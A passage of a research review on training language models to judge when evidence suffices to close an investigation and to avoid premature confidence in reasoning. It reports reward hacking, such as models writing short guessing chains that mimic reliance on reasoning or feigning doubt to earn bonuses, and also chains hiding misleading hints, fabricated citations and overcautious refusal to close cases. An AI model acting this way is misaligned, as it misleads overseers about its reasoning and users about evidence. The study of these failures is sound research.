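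The team therefore also calculated balanced accuracy within each source and averaged the three results. The rule scores exactly 50% on this measure because it makes the same decision for every case from a given source. However, the measure is sensitive to single decisions because only two vehicle-defect cases should close. A different decision on one of them changes a model's average by about eight percentage points.

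### Prompting compared with training

Bi and colleagues first tried to improve Qwen3.5-9B with prompts. In one, they told the model to keep a ledger of hypotheses and mark each as open, favoured or weakened. In another, they used ReAct, a common format in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions.

They then trained the model in two stages. For the first, GPT-6 Sol wrote example investigations while it could see the official analysis and the right decision, and they fine-tuned the model on 545 of these to produce Nautil-SFT. The second stage used reinforcement learning to produce Nautil-RLVR. The model investigated cases itself and received +1 for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one, with small penalties for faults such as citing evidence it had not read.

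| Model (October 2026) | Closed, of cases that should close | Left open, of cases that should stay open | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy within sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 19% | 50% | 48% |
| With ReAct prompt | 64% | 32% | 48% | 48% |
| With ledger prompt | 93% | 18% | 55% | 57% |
| Nautil-SFT | 45% | 94% | 69% | 60% |
| Nautil-RLVR | 81% | 85% | 83% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 59% | 79% | 77% |
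| Source-only rule | 78% | 88% | 83% | 50% |

With the ledger prompt, the model closed more of the cases it should have closed, but it was no better at leaving the others open. A ledger organises hypotheses but doesn't set a standard of proof, unlike the safety rule that made models more cautious about medical questions in Handler and colleagues' tests. With the ReAct prompt, a fifth of the investigations ended without a decision.

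Models may also fail to act on their own judgements. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recognised useless search results but rarely stopped because of them, even when told to. Its remedy is ordinary software that counts the useless results and enforces the stop.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than either prompt, but it made the model too cautious. In one case, a plane's engine stopped after the pilot switched fuel tanks. Tests showed that an unguarded valve, which investigators found switched on, blocked fuel from the tank the pilot had selected. Nautil-SFT misread the tests and left the case open because water might have contaminated the fuel, although its answer included a preflight check that had found no water. Gemini closed the case correctly.

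The model learned to be cautious from examples of cases that stayed open. When Bi and colleagues removed those examples from the training, it never left a case open. With only a tenth of the examples, it closed 7% of the cases it should have closed and left open 85% of the cases it should have left open. More examples mainly taught it when closing was justified.

Reinforcement learning then restored the closure rate to 81% while keeping most of the caution. But the score for Nautil-RLVR may be too high, because the team selected the model from several saved versions using a set that included 22 of the 64 test cases. Those 22 included nine of the ten cases that the source-only rule gets wrong, which best show whether a model does more than recognise the source. On the other 42 cases, Nautil-RLVR scored 86.4%, compared with 98.3% for the rule.

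### Removing the evidence behind a conclusion

One case concerns side air bags that could fail because of faulty electrical connectors. The file includes 5,235 warranty claims, a manufacturer's campaign to repair the connectors, and crash tests with the side air bags disabled. When Bi and colleagues removed two unrelated items, Nautil-SFT closed the case. When they removed the repair campaign and the crash tests, it treated the warranty claims as a sign of a possible component problem and left the case open. With the same evidence removed, the original Qwen3.5-9B closed the case based on the warranty claims alone.

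The table shows how often each model closed the 23 main test cases that should close.

| Model (October 2026) | Complete file | Other evidence removed (control) | Supporting evidence removed | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 93% | 87% | −6 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 100% | 93% | −7 points |
| Nautil-SFT | 51% | 52% | 26% | −26 points |
| Nautil-RLVR | 75% | 77% | 61% | −16 points |
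| GPT-6 Sol | 87% | 83% | 35% | −48 points |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemini still closed nearly every case when the evidence for the conclusion was removed. Nautil-SFT closed half as many of these cases as it did in the control version. This drop is the best evidence that fine-tuning did more than teach the model to recognise sources, since both versions of a case come from the same source and have the same amount of evidence.

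Some of the remaining closures may be legitimate, because the supporting evidence consisted only of what GPT-6 Sol had cited in its example answer, and other items in the file might support the same conclusion. Using its citations also favours GPT-6 Sol in the comparison. With only 23 cases, the difference between Nautil-SFT and Gemini could be due to chance, though it was clear on a set of 20 cases, some about servers, in which the removed facts had no obvious duplicates.

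The ledger seems to have mattered more in training than as a prompt. When Bi and colleagues removed it from the training examples, balanced accuracy rose from 69% to 76%, though this may be due to chance. But the effect of removing the supporting evidence shrank from 26 points to 9. Judged by accuracy alone, the ledger would have looked useless or even harmful.

Models can also miss evidence by not requesting it. In files with more than 100 items, Nautil-SFT typically read only 30 to 40 of them. On the 20 largest files, Nautil-RLVR closed 93% of the cases it should have closed when it chose what to read, but only 61% when it received the whole file. However, its answers matched the official main cause more often when it received the whole file. This suggests that it sometimes closed a case after reading too little, though the two conditions also had different prompts and length limits.

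A long investigation does not guarantee enough evidence. *DoGBench* (September 2026), a test of agents that write documentation, found no clear relationship between how long an agent worked and the type of mistake it made. Some agents worked for a long time and still began writing before finding the decisive evidence.

### Right causes with too much certainty

A model can be right to close a case and still claim more than the evidence supports. In one British rail accident, a train departed with a passenger's coat trapped in its door. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Nautil-SFT all identified the trapped coat. But Gemini also stated as fact that the driver had missed the passenger because of sunlight and poor contrast on the driver's monitor, although the evidence for this was tentative. Qwen3.5-9B cited six items it had never opened, two of which did not exist.

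GPT-6 Sol judged answers to all 64 main test cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers as a check.

| Model (October 2026) | Right cause (GPT-6 Sol) | Overstated (GPT-6 Sol) | Overstated (Claude Sonnet 5) | Right and not overstated (GPT-6 Sol) | Right and not overstated (Claude Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% | 97% | 81% | 3% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84% | 91% | 55% | 9% | 42% |
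| Nautil-SFT | 56% | 35% | 11% | 43% | 63% |
| Nautil-RLVR | 62% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 50% |

Fine-tuning hardly changed how often the model identified the right cause, but it greatly reduced overstatement. The share of the model's causal claims based on evidence it had read and cited rose from 26% to 78%.

Some of the reduction came from Nautil-SFT making fewer claims. It made no causal claim in 27% of its answers, so there was little in those answers to overstate. Even if all the overstatement was in the other answers, the rate among them would be about 48%, half the original rate.

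The judges agreed that the trained models overstated less, but their estimates of the amount of overstatement differed. GPT-6 Sol also wrote the training examples, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Gemini's 91% is especially uncertain, since Claude Sonnet 5 put it at 55%. On a separate sample of 50 answers, none from Gemini, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol found similar amounts of overstatement (72% and 70%), while Claude Sonnet 5 found 28%.

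Nautil-SFT was also poor at explaining why it had left a case open. It named specific missing evidence in only 32% of those answers, while Gemini did so every time it left a case open. An investigator who reads only that "the cause is unresolved" learns little about what to look for next.

### Why two rewards failed

Bi and colleagues also tried rewarding answer quality along with correct decisions. The model received +1 or −1 for its decision, plus a score between −1 and +1 for the judged quality of its answer. After ten training steps, it closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed, but its answers had the highest average quality score of any version they trained, and GPT-6 Sol judged only 19% of them overstated.

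Leaving aside the penalties for format, a wrong decision can never score higher than a right one, because a wrong decision with the best possible quality and a right decision with the worst both score 0. But the reward can still teach the model to write better explanations for wrong decisions, because the training method compares eight attempts at the same case and reinforces the better ones. If all eight leave open a case that should close, they all receive −1 for the decision, and the quality score determines which ones the training reinforces.

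Nautil-SFT left open more than half of the cases it should have closed, so this probably happened often. Bi and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly. When they counted quality only if the decision was correct, the model did not collapse, but its balanced accuracy rose by only 3.8 points, compared with 14.1 for the reward based on the decision alone. An earlier design failed differently, because its judge of how well models updated their hypotheses gave higher scores to models that did not update them.

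Simpler rewards can also lead a model to abstain from everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses training in which a model earns nothing for abstaining and loses points for wrong answers. This can happen if answering loses points on average. Nautil's reward reduces this risk by penalising a model for leaving open a case it should close.

Rewarding only the decision may have made closure depend less on the evidence. Removing the supporting evidence lowered the closure rate by 26 points before reinforcement learning and 16 points afterwards. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance, but other measures also got worse. For example, the share of answers that addressed alternative explanations fell from 38% to 17%.

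This reward is the same for a justified decision as for a lucky one. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an object hidden under one of four cups. After an agent lifts two cups without finding it, a guess between the other two is right half the time. A reward for the right answer reinforces the lucky guess as strongly as an answer the agent reached by lifting another cup.

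Sin and colleagues instead had the simulator calculate which answers were still consistent with the evidence, and penalised guesses even when they were right. In November 2026, on three sets of visual tasks, the trained agents answered with sufficient evidence in 51%, 12% and 74% of attempts, up from 8%, 0.4% and 36%. They did better because they waited for more evidence; with the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before.

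Nobody can calculate such exact probabilities for a plane crash, but developers can train a model on cases that differ only in the evidence. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of nearly identical investigations in medical diagnosis and mathematics, where the model should stop in one and continue in the other. They found that this improved both efficiency and success compared with other fine-tuning methods. Bi and colleagues began a similar reinforcement learning run that included cases with the evidence removed, but stopped it early and did not test it fully.

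### Stronger models and unfamiliar cases

Bi and colleagues conclude that more capable models are not necessarily better at deciding when to close a case. Their main evidence comes from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they call a frontier model. Google released it on 2 September 2026 (Doshi and Popa, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*). But Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* that Google calls it a "workhorse" model, so it may not represent the strongest models available at the time.

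GPT-6 Sol, which had no Nautil training, is a counterexample. It had a balanced accuracy of 82% and responded more strongly to missing evidence than any other model. Claude Sonnet 5, the judge, rated only 5% of GPT-6 Sol's answers as overstated. GPT-6 Sol did have two advantages. The team kept only cases for which GPT-6 Sol had written an acceptable example investigation, and the judge's reference material included its earlier answers. Even so, its results suggest that a capable general model can show this restraint without special training.

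The trained models' judgement may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Bi and colleagues tested them on 20 medical cases, eight of which included the finding that confirmed the diagnosis.

| Model (October 2026) | Closed, of 8 medical cases that should close | Left open, of 12 that should stay open | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88% | 6% | 47% |
| Nautil-SFT | 25% | 92% | 58% |
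| Nautil-RLVR | 33% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 33% | 67% |

Training on accidents and faults also made the model much more cautious about medical cases, but it then missed most of the diagnoses that the evidence supported. Nautil-SFT closed none of the 18 software faults that it should have closed.

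## Training a model not to commit early

Bi and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a case has enough evidence to close. Training might also stop a model from settling too soon on a question that already contains all the evidence. Gai, Zeng and colleagues made the most direct attempt in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (May 2026). They reported that chains of thought contain more faulty reasoning when the model settles early, and that reinforcement learning can make models settle later and answer better.

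### Confidence trajectories

Gai and colleagues cut each chain at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and forced several answers at each point. The share of these answers that match the model's own final answer is its confidence at that point. The eleven shares in order form a confidence trajectory. (*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) had already used the term for a similar curve.)

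They then calculated the rank correlation between confidence and position in the chain. This ranks the shares from lowest to highest and measures how closely the ranks follow the order of the cuts. A value of 1 means that confidence rose throughout, and 0 means no overall trend. They classed chains below 0.4 as prematurely confident and the rest as progressively confident, called "early" and "gradual" below. The trajectories in this table are invented, with ten forced answers at each cut.

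| Invented chain | Share matching the final answer, from 0% to 100% of the chain | Rank correlation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles gradually | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | Gradual |
| Settled from the start | 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.29 | Early |
| Settled from the start, with one small rise | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.87 | Gradual |
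| Undecided until the end | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.15 | Early |

The method sorts the first two chains sensibly but gets the last two wrong, because a rank correlation ignores how high the confidence is. The early group may therefore include chains in which the model wavered to the end. A second measure, which accounts for the size of the rise, sorted more than 87% of chains the same way, so these cases may be uncommon.

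### Early confidence and faulty reasoning

The team applied this to two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. OpenAI's o3-mini split each chain into single claims and checked each one against the question and the claims before it. The questions came from MuSR, GPQA, the LSAT (the US law school admission test) and CSQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

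| Questions (May 2026) | Flaws per chain, early | Flaws per chain, gradual | Chains with a flaw, early | Chains with a flaw, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Early chains had 2.8 times as many flaws as gradual ones on CSQA, but only 9% more on MuSR, where gradual chains had more flaws at some of the cut-offs used to separate the two groups. Shen and Yao, studying other models, found that wrong first answers survived reasoning most often on MuSR. The measure may therefore be least informative on tasks where early errors are most likely to persist.

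Wrong answers tend to come with bad reasoning, so the team repeated the comparison using only correct answers. On CSQA, with a cut-off of 0.5, 12.5% of early chains had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of gradual ones. With a cut-off of 0.45, the figures were 7.4% and 5.0%. Such a large change between neighbouring cut-offs suggests the result depends on a few chains, although early chains did worse at every cut-off the team tried.

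The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. One CSQA question asks what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder does not prevent people from going to jail but causes it, and then chose "go to jail" instead of the expected answer, "find god".

Gai and colleagues' example linking this flaw to early confidence is less convincing. The question asks which ideas James might not like. The model wrote that James would probably favour a "control model" and answered "manual". At least 92% of forced answers matched this answer from the start, so the model had settled early. But the correct answer should exclude what James favours, so "manual" does not contradict the reasoning.

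The shape of a trajectory does seem somewhat related to the quality of the reasoning. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2025) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Among chains that ended correctly, this probability rose more consistently in those that GPT-5 judged coherent than in those that reached the answer through faulty logic. Neither study shows that settling early causes the faults, since a poor understanding of the question could cause both.

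### How the training works

The training builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem eight times and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of attempts with positive advantages and less likely to produce the text of those with negative advantages.

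Gai and colleagues added a method they call progressive confidence shaping. They force answers at six points in each attempt, and *c* is the share of correct answers at each point. They then adjust the advantage:

new advantage = old advantage − η × (0.5*c*₀ + 0.3*c*₂₀ + 0.1*c*₄₀ − 0.1*c*₆₀ − 0.3*c*₈₀ − 0.5*c*₁₀₀)

The subscripts give the percentage of the chain completed, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. Confidence in the first half lowers the advantage, and confidence in the second half raises it. The idea is that the written steps cannot have produced an answer that was already fixed at the start.

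The training compares forced answers with the correct answer, whereas the study of reasoning flaws compared them with the model's own final answer. Using the correct answer lets the team reuse the existing grading program and give partial credit to failed attempts that came close. But it also changes what the method can detect, as these invented trajectories show.

| Invented attempt | Share of correct forced answers, from 0% to 100% | Weighted sum | Effect on the advantage |
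|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise to the right answer | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.70 | Bonus |
| Sudden switch to the right answer | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.90 | Largest bonus |
| Right from start to end | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | None |
| Wrong from start to end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | None |
| Right at first, then wrong | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.90 | Penalty |

When a model settles on a wrong answer in its first line and never reconsiders, it has closed prematurely, but the adjustment leaves that attempt's advantage unchanged. The adjustment discourages this failure only indirectly, by favouring other attempts that work their way to the right answer. It most heavily penalises attempts that abandon a right answer, which is a different fault.

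### Results by task and model size

Countdown works like the 24 Game, but with a different target each time. Both versions use four numbers, each up to 10 in the easy version and up to 30 in the hard one. DAPO and HMMT, like AIME, are sets of competition mathematics problems, and SciQA has multiple-choice science questions.

| Task and model (May 2026) | Ordinary training | With confidence shaping |
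|---|---|---|
| Easy Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Hard Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| SciQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| SciQA, Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| SciQA, Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard DAPO problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| AIME 2025, 64 attempts allowed, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| HMMT 2025, 64 attempts allowed, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.0% | 16.7% |

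Shaping helped in every comparison, but the gains are small except on hard Countdown. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 6.6-point gain means the model solved 13 instead of 11. On HMMT it solved five instead of three, and the team had used HMMT results to choose which saved version of the model to test. The largest SciQA gain came from the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored lower than the 4-billion model after ordinary training, so that ordinary training run may have gone badly.

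The 42-point gain on hard Countdown is surprising because the team set η to only 0.01 there. The adjustment could never exceed 0.009, whereas a single correct attempt in a group of eight has an ordinary advantage of about 2.5. Such a small adjustment should matter mostly when all eight attempts fail, since every ordinary advantage is then zero and only partial credit guides training. Yet accuracy rose by 24 points even when the team applied the adjustment only to correct attempts, which removes partial credit.

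Some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. After ordinary training, the model solved 19.1% of the hard puzzles in one attempt and only 24.0% in 128, so its attempts were apparently much alike. With shaping, it solved 81.2% in 128 attempts. Any method that kept the attempts varied might have closed part of this gap.

The share of hard Countdown chains with a reasoning flaw also fell, from 93.5% to 45.5%. Most of that drop reflects the gain in accuracy, because the checking program counts a wrong final equation as a flaw. Among correct answers, the share fell from 23.5% to 9.2%, which is better evidence that the reasoning improved.

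On a safety benchmark, the team added a misleading hint to maths problems, such as a wrong answer credited to a professor, and checked whether the chain mentioned it. Shaping raised the share of problems in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B mentioned the hint from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, so the chain still omitted it most of the time.

### Why ordinary training can make early commitment worse

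Gai and colleagues found that hard Countdown puzzles encouraged early commitment, even though a quick guess at a hard problem is usually wrong. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does. If a model works through the sums and fails in seven of eight attempts, but in the eighth writes down an equation at once and happens to be right, ordinary training rewards that guess.

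They separate two influences. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate a model becomes when it learns to build up to its answers instead of settling early. They estimated this by training one model with η at +1 and another at −1. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model writes gradual chains early in training. They tested four versions of Countdown, which is a small number, and the results matched the theory's predictions when two versions had the same level of one influence but differed on the other.

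The early-commitment score also makes the model seem to commit earlier on hard problems than it does. The score is an average of weighted sums, and a failed chain that never reached the right answer counts as 0, the same as one that was right from the start. After ordinary training, the score was −0.276 on easy puzzles and −0.018 on hard ones, where values nearer zero suggest earlier commitment. But the model also failed far more of the hard puzzles. If failed chains contribute nothing, dividing by accuracy gives about −0.35 per correct chain on easy puzzles and −0.09 on hard ones. The gap stays at about 0.26, which suggests that failures alone do not explain it.

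In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks and measured how much cutting the reasoning chain short changed the probability of the model's answer. After training, the answer depended less on the chain in 19 tasks but more in others, including Countdown. This dependence increased reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, as one would expect if training strengthens reasoning once the model has found reasoning that works.

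Training a model on good reasoning chains before reinforcement learning helped, as expected. On eight tasks where Qwen2.5-3B hardly used its chains, accuracy stalled at about 30% with ordinary training. When the team first trained it on enough example chains from o3-mini, accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63%, and the answers depended much more on the reasoning.

### Learning to look undecided

A model trained in this way might learn to delay its answer without deliberating more. For example, it could begin with a wrong candidate and then "discover" the right one halfway through, which would earn the largest bonus in the table above. It would not need to intend this, because training strengthens any habit that raises the score. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple case in which one reward penalised a model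 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in its reasoning, to stop it from copying the answer there. The model learned never to write the answer in its reasoning, and its performance fell well below the baseline.

In *CRoS* (2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with rewards closer to confidence shaping. In October 2026, they trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. Two of the rewards favoured correct reasoning chains that gave a different answer when cut short.

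| Reward for Gemma-3-4B (October 2026) | Accuracy on trained puzzles | Accuracy on new puzzles | Average tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 34.5% | 41.8% | 1,890 |
| Plus change of answer when cut short | 33.0% | 34.2% | 350 |
| Plus change in the answer's probability when cut short | 32.5% | 34.2% | 316 |
| Plus sensitivity to the order of steps (CRoS) | 34.5% | 46.8% | 1,762 |

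With the two cutting rewards, the model wrote short chains with little useful content, and only 27% and 30% of them, respectively, explicitly derived the answer. According to the team, a model that has worked out very little must guess, so its answer changes wherever someone cuts the chain, which looks like dependence on reasoning.

The damage was small on the trained puzzles and much larger on new ones. Qinan Yu and colleagues tested models on the tasks they had trained them for, which may be why they had better results with the probability-based reward. In their tests, it increased dependence on the chain while accuracy stayed about the same.

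Confidence shaping is harder to exploit by guessing, because it rewards rising confidence in the correct answer, and a guess is usually wrong. The trained models were also more accurate, and flaws were less common among their correct chains, which suggests that they learned more than how to appear doubtful. But Gai and colleagues did not check the trained models with an activation probe, which might detect an answer that does not show up in the text or the forced answers. Most of their tests also used the same kinds of problems as the training.

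The CRoS reward shuffles the steps of a correct chain instead of cutting it, and rewards the model if this makes its answer less probable, on the theory that order matters only when later steps build on earlier ones. This gave the best accuracy on new puzzles. However, on three tests of questions that a model should decline, the trained model declined less often than after ordinary training. The largest difference was 64.9% against 68.7%, and on the hardest test it was 4.0% against 7.6%. Making a model rely more on its reasoning may therefore make it more likely to answer when it has too little information.

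### Easy questions

Early confidence is often justified on easy questions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this on Gemma by changing one step in its chain of thought and having it continue from there. Changes to the wording of school maths solutions affected 6.5% of outcomes, while changes to numbers in harder multi-step arithmetic affected 64.5%. Difficulty explained far more of the variation than the type of change. Qinan Yu and colleagues found that on tasks where the trained model barely used its chain of thought, training it to answer directly worked about as well.

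Confidence shaping gives a larger bonus to an attempt that loses the right answer and recovers it than to one that goes straight there, although it does not penalise an answer that is right from start to finish. Suppose two attempts at an easy question both begin with a 0.8 share of correct forced answers. One goes straight to the answer (0.8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), for a weighted sum of −0.10. The other loses the answer and finds it again (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 1, 1), for a sum of −0.41, and so gets about four times the bonus for the same result. The gain on easy Countdown suggests that this did no serious harm there. For the maths experiments, the team avoided most of this effect by training only on problems that the original model solved less than 40% of the time.

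Other researchers treat reasoning after an early commitment as wasted computation and try to make models stop sooner. S-GRPO, a 2025 method described in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), gives larger rewards for correct answers that come earlier in the chain. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped models once their answers were stable, which shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

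*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) tries to remove only the padding. Its method, ProFIL, finds the first point at which the model answers correctly if forced to, and trains an activation probe to recognise text written after that point. During reinforcement learning, reasoning chains with too much of this text receive no reward, even if their final answers are correct. The model can therefore settle on an answer early without penalty, as long as it then stops.

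In May 2026, this filtering reduced the share of padded chains on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 26.7% to 7.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Before the filtering, the third of chains with the most padding were right about 33% of the time and the third with the least about 9%, so continuing after settling on an answer was associated with success. A separate judge, GPT-4.1, also found less padding after training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to evade the probe. The effect on accuracy was unclear, because peak accuracy during training rose from 30% to 37% but accuracy on the final test fell from 21.4% to 18.3%, and each condition had only one training run.

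### Larger models

Gai and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. They expect larger models to benefit more, because early confidence was more common in the 8-billion version of Qwen3 than in the 1.7-billion version, even before reinforcement learning. But a larger model can also answer more questions without working them out, and early confidence was more common among its correct answers too. Some of the increase may be justified confidence, which training should not reduce. The SciQA gains also do not rise steadily with model size, at 4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points.

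The computation required need not rule out larger experiments. In Countdown, the method forces ten answers at each of six points, or 480 for every eight attempts at a puzzle. For maths and science, the team read the probability of the correct answer directly, which takes one calculation per point. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models of up to 235 billion parameters to write chains that better reveal what influenced their answers. Their method rewards chains that help another model predict the first model's responses to altered questions. This shows that such training is possible at that size, but it doesn't show that confidence shaping would work.

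The method also needs a correct answer to compare with at every cut, which open investigations, unlike puzzles, usually lack. As of early December 2026, no independent team appeared to have published a replication. The closest outside test, the cutting rewards in *CRoS*, lowered accuracy on new puzzles.
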